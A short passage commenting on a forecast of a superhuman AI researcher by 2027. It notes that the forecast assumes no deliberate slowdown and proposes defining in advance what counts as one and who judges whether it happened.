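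The group's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 will be due soon, but it assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If companies or governments deliberately slow AI down substantially and 2027 ends without such a system, the forecast can't be scored. To avoid a later dispute, the forecasters could say now what would count as a substantial slowdown and who will decide whether one happened.
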